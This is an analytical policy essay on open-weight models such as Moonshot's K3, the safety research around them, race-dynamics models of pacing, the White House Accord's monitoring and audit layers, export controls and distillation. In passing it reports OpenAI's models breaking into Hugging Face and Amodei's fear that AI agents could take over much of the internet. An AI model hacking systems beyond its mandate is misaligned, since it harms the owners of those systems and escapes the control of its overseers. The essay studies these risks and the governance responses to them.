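The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai sets some limits relative to the best closed models and others that are fixed. It calls for the most intensive testing when an open model exceeds the best closed ones, standard testing when it is about equal, and lighter testing when it is well behind. If closed models improve, a model as capable as K3 would therefore qualify for lighter testing next year than this year, although it could do just as much harm to a society whose defences hadn't improved. The framework's fixed red lines guard against this, and it also calls for developers to review periodically whether risks have accumulated. Under the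 framework, an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, since nobody can monitor its users.

### Has safety work moved toward open models?

A good answer would need counts of papers, grants and staff over several years, which nobody appears to have published. They would also have to separate a shift from general growth, since work on open models could expand without taking resources from work on closed ones.

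Research on making open-weight models safe began before the low-cost entrants. A 2023 paper proposed "self-destructing" models that would resist retraining for harmful purposes, and a well-known method for tamper-resistant safeguards appeared in August 2024, five months before DeepSeek's R1. Meta was already publishing the weights of strong models then, so researchers had reason to work on the problem even without DeepSeek.

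The gpt-oss study is more clearly connected to the entrants. Altman said that Chinese open models had influenced OpenAI's decision to publish weights, and OpenAI developed its worst-case test to prepare for that release. In this case, competition from low-cost developers produced new safety research at a frontier lab. But a single project is little evidence of how OpenAI divides its safety staff.

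Nvidia announced an alliance of companies for open and secure AI on 27 July 2026, the day Moonshot published K3's weights. Planning for the alliance had probably started before K3 went on sale eleven days earlier, since companies rarely organise one that quickly. The American lab Thinking Machines published *A Safe Path to Open Weights* on 31 July.

The safeguards that developers report are easier to count. Casper and colleagues looked for five kinds of safety work in the technical reports of those ten leading open model families, as of October 2025.

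| Safety work | Families whose reports mention it |
|---|---|
| Choosing training data for safety | 6 of 10 |
| Testing altered versions of the model | 1 of 10 |
| Training to resist alteration | 0 of 10 |
| Releasing in stages | 0 of 10 |
| Ways to trace copies of the model | 0 of 10 |

The reports for DeepSeek-R1 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 mention none of the five. Developers may do such work without reporting it, and the survey predates K3 and GLM-5.3. But Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which could easily have paid for tests of altered models, didn't report any either. The ten reports give no sign that the surge of open releases in 2025 had made such safeguards normal practice at either low-cost or wealthy developers. Casper and colleagues think private companies have limited incentives to develop them. The public benefits if a model is hard to misuse, but its developer bears the cost and any loss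 of performance.

Governments have shown more interest, though unevenly. The UK AI Security Institute has a team working on safeguards, and its researchers helped run *Deep Ignorance* and co-wrote the survey. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes safer open-weight models among its priorities. A Chinese cybersecurity standards committee has asked model providers and open-source communities to agree on rules and tell users about the risks. By contrast, the US government's voluntary safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models (MacCarthy, *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, 2026). US government testers examine Chinese open models but can't require changes to them.

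Even the new technical research isn't a clear case of effort moving from closed models to open ones, because it helps both kinds of developer. A closed lab can use the same methods to give ordinary customers a model without dangerous knowledge and give approved laboratories the full version. Rathi and two of the researchers behind the removable modules work at Anthropic, which keeps the weights of its best models private. Some of this research would probably exist without DeepSeek and Moonshot.

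### What outsiders can do with open models

Open weights also let outsiders do some safety research that they can't do through a chat window. They can examine how a model represents a lie, retrain it to see whether a fault persists, or repeat another group's experiment on exactly the same model. Casper and colleagues credit R1's release with enabling independent safety research on a model near the frontier. O'Brien's team also published its models, so other researchers can compare versions that differ only in their training data or added safeguards.

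The weak refusals of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 can help defenders as well as attackers. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because the safeguards on American frontier models had blocked its requests, Axios reported.

Meanwhile, the leading American labs have tightened access to their strongest systems, for example by requiring registration for hacking models. Outside researchers may therefore have better open models to study but learn less about frontier systems. A finding about K3 may not hold for a Claude or GPT model with different training, and some dangers may appear first in models that no outsider can examine.

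A closed lab can let outsiders study a model without publishing its weights by giving selected auditors full access, including to the model's internal workings. The UK AI Security Institute considers such audits one of the two most important techniques for managing open-weight risks, alongside choosing the training data. Audits would allow much of the same research as open weights, but the lab would decide who gets access and could withdraw it from a critic, whereas nobody can withdraw K3 from researchers who have already downloaded it.

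## Slowing down while a cheap follower stays outside the agreement

The main objection to pacing, which means deliberately developing more slowly so that safety work can keep up, is that a lab outside the agreement might overtake the labs that slow down. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google slowed down and Moonshot did not, Moonshot might take the lead. The next dangerous capability would then appear first at a company with weaker safeguards, which would probably release the model for anyone to download. The more careful labs would have given up their lead and much of their influence while delaying the danger only slightly.

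The leaders had only a 64-day lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro when it was released. If they worked at half speed and Moonshot kept its pace, that lead would be gone in 128 days. Labs that foresee this may decide never to slow down. Leavy (2026) objects that Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is "a gift to China".

The objection assumes that a follower can keep up its pace without the leaders' help, has enough computing power to pass them, and would still want to race once it had caught up.

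### Would the follower slow down too?

Followers save time and money by distilling the leaders' models and borrowing their methods, so they might also slow down if the leaders did. Suppose, for illustration, that half of Moonshot's progress comes from the leaders and shrinks in proportion when they slow down. If the leaders worked at half speed, Moonshot would work at three-quarters speed, and the 64-day lead would last 256 days, compared with 128 if Moonshot kept its full speed. A company that could only copy could never overtake the leaders, because it would have nothing left to copy once it caught up.

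How the leaders slow down also matters. If they keep training but delay their releases, followers have less to copy while the leaders' private models go on improving. If they train more slowly but release everything, followers can learn from the existing models until they have caught up.

However, DeepSeek and Moonshot have made advances of their own and published them. Followers could therefore build on one another's work while the American labs waited.

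Computing power is a separate limit. In written answers published by U.S. Congress (2025), a witness said that Chinese labs needed up to four times as much computing power as American ones to reach the same capabilities, and that DeepSeek's founder had acknowledged a chip shortage. Those answers were published a year before Kimi K3. A chip shortage would matter most if AI systems did much of the research themselves, because a lab with more chips could run more of them.

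A disaster would also hurt the follower and its country. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, if the danger is great enough, a leading firm slows down whatever its rival does. But a follower in that model races until it catches up, because the firm in front creates all the danger. So the shared danger gives a follower a reason to stop once it has caught up with the leaders, but hardly any before then. The follower also has to believe the danger is real, and DeepSeek and Z.ai have published little to suggest that it affects their plans.

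### What evidence would decide it

Pauses by the leading labs, such as the pause in releasing new advanced models that Anthropic announced in November 2026, could show how much followers depend on those labs. If Chinese developers rely on distilling the newest American models, their progress should slow some months into a long pause, even if their chip supply doesn't change. If it doesn't slow, the objection is stronger. Anthropic's withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June provides little evidence, because Moonshot must have done most of K3's training before then.

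We could test the limit on computing power by comparing followers' progress before and after a large change in their chip supply. Private tests would measure that progress better than public ones, since developers can train for public tests.

The hardest question to answer is what a follower would do after catching up, because none has clearly caught up in every area. Z.ai's two-week delay in releasing GLM-5.3's weights is weak evidence that an entrant may become more careful as its models become more dangerous. A longer delay while no American lab was ahead would be much stronger evidence.

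### What one lab achieves by slowing alone

Gan's race model shows how rivals might respond if a single lab held back. Three equal labs start by putting 50% of their computing power into capability research, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. One then commits to a lower share, and the other two choose their best responses.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Catastrophe, one lab restrained | Catastrophe, same rule for all three |
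|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

In the first row, one lab almost stops its capability research, and its rivals also slow, from 50% to 35%, rather than speeding up. In the model, this achieves about 27% of the reduction in risk that a common rule would.

But this response depends on the size of the prize and the number of labs. When one lab slows, each rival becomes more likely to win, which can make extra speed more profitable but also gives the rival more to lose in a catastrophe. For a small slowdown by one of N equal labs, Gan shows that rivals also slow down if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value each lab keeps without winning, and speed up if it is less. With three labs this threshold is 3, the same as the ratio in the main calculation, so rivals there would not respond to a very small slowdown. With four labs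 it is 8. Adding an equal competitor could therefore make rivals speed up when they would otherwise have slowed slightly, unless they were already at full speed.

A voluntary promise by all the labs to slow down would not hold either, because once they had all slowed down, each lab would gain by secretly speeding up.

### How much delay a lead can buy

The table above doesn't cover the case in the objection, where all the leaders slow down together and a weaker developer stays outside. We can get some idea of it by asking how much risk the leaders would remove if they delayed only by the length of their lead. We calculated the 2-month figures below with Gan's formulas and took the others from the paper.

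| Delay by all three leaders | Length of the takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 75% |
| 2 months | 20 months | about 71% |
| At most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |
| 51 months, the labs' best common pace | 69 months | 6% |

In this model, a 64-day lead would add very little safety, while a one-year lead would add a lot. The probabilities leave out any danger from the developer outside the agreement, so they are too favourable to pacing.

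The model's result is similar if the outsider starts level with the leaders but has only 5% of each one's computing power and learns nothing from them. The outsider would take about 38 months to complete the takeoff, as calculated earlier. The leaders could delay by 12 months and still finish first, but at their best common pace they would finish 31 months after the outsider.

### The employees' letter

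Employees of the leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026, the day after Moonshot published K3's weights. It had 1,324 signatories when Willison described it, including Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence.

The signatories of the frontier lab employees' open letter wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" automated AI development (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for setting a deliberate pace. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask for a pause. Fortune (2026) suggested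 that they chose their careful, slightly vague wording with the regulatory climate in mind.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the labs' position to a game in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. If the comparison holds, checking on rivals will help only if someone can also punish a lab that cheats. But at moderate levels of danger in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm wants to slow down as long as it expects its rival to do the same. Good ways for labs to check on each other, which the employees asked for, might then be enough without penalties.

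### Amodei's plan and its China clause

In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI systems had begun to speed up AI research sharply since the summer, and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of AI agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet. An extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could, he thought, greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

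- Every frontier lab gives outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
- Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because the law restricts some kinds of coordination between competitors.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

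Amodei accepted much of the follower objection. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that his essay argues democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei wrote that those projects would take the risks American labs were avoiding, and could give China military dominance even if nothing went wrong.

The plan has a gap, because a year or two is far longer than the 64 days between K3.1 Pro and the closed models, or the roughly four months by which American government testers estimated GLM-5.3 was behind. The United States would need a longer lead, or China would have to join. Amodei's second essay, from November, supports talks with China while keeping the export controls on chips. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has argued that Washington could establish a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing loopholes in the controls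 and acting against distillation. This is a forecast, and Anthropic would benefit from both measures.

The second essay also proposes making labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to help build the next one. Lifland (2026) estimated the effect of this wait in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
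|---|---|---|
| 14 days, which Anthropic is trying voluntarily | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days, proposed for law | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These are the middle values of wide ranges and assume that labs apply the rule to every improvement. Even so, the delay in the last column is longer than K3.1 Pro's lag. If followers kept their pace, Amodei's proposal could delay labs by more than the lead he wants to protect, at least as public tests measure it. A lab might also keep selling a model during its waiting period, in which case a developer outside the agreement could use the model for research before the lab that built it could.

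Lifland draws a different conclusion from the short lead. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible to show that the United States is serious, and then negotiating. Under his plan, if China insisted on racing, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Gan's results also favour a delay of years, but they are not independent support because the model's main assumptions come from the AI Futures Project.

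The project also prefers a cap on the computing power that labs use for AI research. If the cap were a fixed amount, a low-cost entrant could sign up and change almost nothing.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed a safety agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reported that Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. Neither DeepSeek, Moonshot nor any other Chinese company signed. Amazon has since published the weights of its Ergo model, so the open-weight developers outside the accord include one of the richest companies in the world.

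Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- internal monitoring of what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that makes sure the monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent board committee that oversees the results

The companies also said they would work to stop their AI tools from hacking into systems in unintended ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Amodei called it only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

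The accord also sets no limit on speed. Each lab would gain as much from hurrying as before, so Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race. Audits could still lower the risk by making labs do more safety work. But in the case described earlier, where every lab spends a quarter of its computing power on safety, racing labs still face a 53.6% chance of catastrophe. Adding a common limit on research would cut that to 4.1%. If audits instead made safety research more productive, labs would race faster, which would cancel roughly 26% to 34% of the benefit.

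That reading fairly describes what the companies signed, though it may undervalue the outside auditors. A future agreement on speed would need people inside each lab who could tell whether the lab was complying, and the accord could help put them there. The accord's weakness is that the companies don't have to publish what the auditors find. Even making its four layers compulsory would not limit speed.

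An agreement that did limit speed would raise a legal problem, because rivals who agree to hold back may violate competition law. Gan cites a law firm's warning that even the accord's regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns.

### Export controls and their record

The United States imposed broad controls on chip exports to China in October 2022. The controls have probably made Chinese labs' work more expensive, since executives at both DeepSeek and Moonshot have described a shortage of computing power. But they have not kept Chinese models far behind. The lag on Raschka's measure halved between R1 and K3.1 Pro, while the controls were in force. We don't know how short the lag would have been without them.

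Smuggling and rented computing power weaken chip export controls. When the Trump administration was replacing the previous administration's worldwide chip export rules in 2025, Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended cracking down harder on smuggling to China but giving partners such as India and Poland better access to chips. It warned that overly strict controls would cut American companies off from large markets and probably slow AI development. People who favour pacing might see slower development as a benefit.

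Legislators have since tried to close the gaps. The American Action Forum describes how controls have spread from chips to related technologies and lists four proposals to extend them: the MATCH Act, the Remote Access Security Act, the Chip Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act.

Controls can also slow the leaders. Export rules took Anthropic's two best models off the market in June 2026, and Fortune also recounts limits on GPT-5.6. Neither measure restricted Moonshot, which launched K3 in July. For a few weeks, the government held back American releases while a Chinese developer was free to continue, which created a small version of the situation in the objection.

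### Distillation and the pressure on Trump

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to The Decoder. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which could look like an ordinary customer's use. OpenAI and Google also condemned the practice.

Anthropic argues for government action on the grounds that distillation takes much less computing power than training from scratch, so it lets Chinese labs get round part of the chip shortage. Chhabra (2025) made the same case in Senate testimony. In a July 2026 statement on open weights, Anthropic said distillation could bring Chinese labs within a few months of the American frontier but could not bring them level or put them ahead. If that is right, the follower objection is weaker, because a follower that depended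 on distillation could shorten the leaders' lead but not overtake them.

Anthropic considered the open weights "far less relevant" than the Chinese state's backing for the companies involved. As Willison noted, it also said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Separating open weights from state backing is sensible when the concern is which country leads, but it helps less with misuse, since anyone can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model whether or not a government supported its developer.

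K3 made the issue urgent for the White House. CNA's *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026) reported on 24 July that many companies preferred Chinese models to more powerful but more expensive American ones. An open letter published that day argued that open weights made safeguards easier to develop, a claim Amodei rejected, according to Forkast. Forkast also reported that the Commerce Department was investigating allegations that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model. The investigation is thin evidence about K3 because it doesn't establish that the allegations are true.

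Restrictions on Chinese models would protect the leaders' sales more than their technical lead. American companies might stop using K3, but Moonshot could still train K3's successor, and nobody could recall the copies already in circulation. Acting against fraudulent accounts would slow a follower more, if American companies and officials could detect enough of them.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

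American and Chinese officials discussed AI at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported that they planned a protocol on best practices for keeping criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Beijing wanted to talk because the United States was ahead. Ten weeks later, Moonshot published K3's weights, which any non-state group can download.

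During Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September, the White House took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. But on 2 October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had turned down wider cooperation with China.

Neither the planned protocol nor the hotline concerns the speed of development. A hotline could help contain an accident, but a pacing agreement would need information about training runs that haven't gone wrong. As of early December 2026, there was no international agreement on pace for a Chinese entrant to join.

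### Does pacing protect the incumbents?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that when Amodei proposed slowing the race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. He doubts that the industry should regulate itself at all.

The suspicion that a coordinated slowdown favors whoever is ahead has some basis. If every lab slows by the same amount, their order stays the same, and in Gan's model a common rule leaves each lab's chance of winning unchanged. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give labs time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Outside evaluators and risk assessments would also take a larger share of a small company's revenue than of Anthropic's.

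Export controls and action against distillation mainly hurt Anthropic's competitors. Outside evaluators, the waiting period and the pause in releases burden Anthropic itself, which has accepted them without waiting for its rivals. These burdens are modest so far. Anthropic also said it would delay a large training run by six weeks, which would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days according to Lifland's model. A proposal can benefit the company that makes it and still reduce risk, so Anthropic's motives don't settle whether the rules are good, but they are a good reason to have someone else write and enforce them.

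### Is there a race worth running?

Other critics object to the idea that the United States must stay ahead of China. Bauschard accepts that democracies need strong AI but asks what they are supposed to lead in. One country could have the best language model while the other had more robots, factories and energy, and having a slightly higher-ranked model doesn't give a country more drones. He also finds a contradiction in Amodei's first essay, where Amodei warns that humans may lose control of AI but assumes that whichever country builds it first will control it.

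He adds that a large American lead could be dangerous. If Chinese leaders thought the United States was about to gain a permanent advantage, they might attack Taiwan or sabotage American AI projects. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* also criticises American policy for treating advanced AI as a source of unspecified strategic advantages.

These arguments are stronger against a general ranking of countries than against particular fears. For example, a few months' lead in finding software flaws could matter a great deal if the other side couldn't fix them in time. But given these arguments, supporters of the race need to say which capability they fear and how long a lead in it would last.

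Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that a close follower is a reason to stop racing. They imagine a ten-mile race in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner with a 9.5-mile head start should run, but two runners who start level should agree to cancel the race, because each has a serious chance of dying. By the same reasoning, if R1 showed that China had nearly caught up, the United States should have become more interested in a truce.

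Their argument also covers races in which a large lead is worth disproportionately more than a small one. When the two sides are almost level, a little extra effort gains either side very little, and the other can match it. *Racing to the Precipice* finds the opposite, that a closer runner-up makes the leader take more risks. The teams in that model can't cancel the race, so the disagreement is largely about whether a truce is possible.

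Goldstein and Salib propose a joint American and Chinese lab at the frontier, with shared profits and control. Each country would still have to check that the other wasn't secretly building something better. Goldstein and Salib think such checks are feasible because the best models will need large, conspicuous data centres. They reason that if DeepSeek can do a lot with a small cluster, someone using the same methods on a huge one can do far more. They may be right about the best models, but a model can be dangerous without being the best, and inspectors looking for huge data centres could miss a developer like DeepSeek.

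By contrast, Anthropic argues in its scenarios for 2028 that the United States is most likely to engage China successfully on safety if it first secures its advantage in computing power. Bessent's explanation of Beijing's interest in talks fits that view. But the country with the large lead also has to want a deal, and Trump turned down wider cooperation while American models were still ahead.
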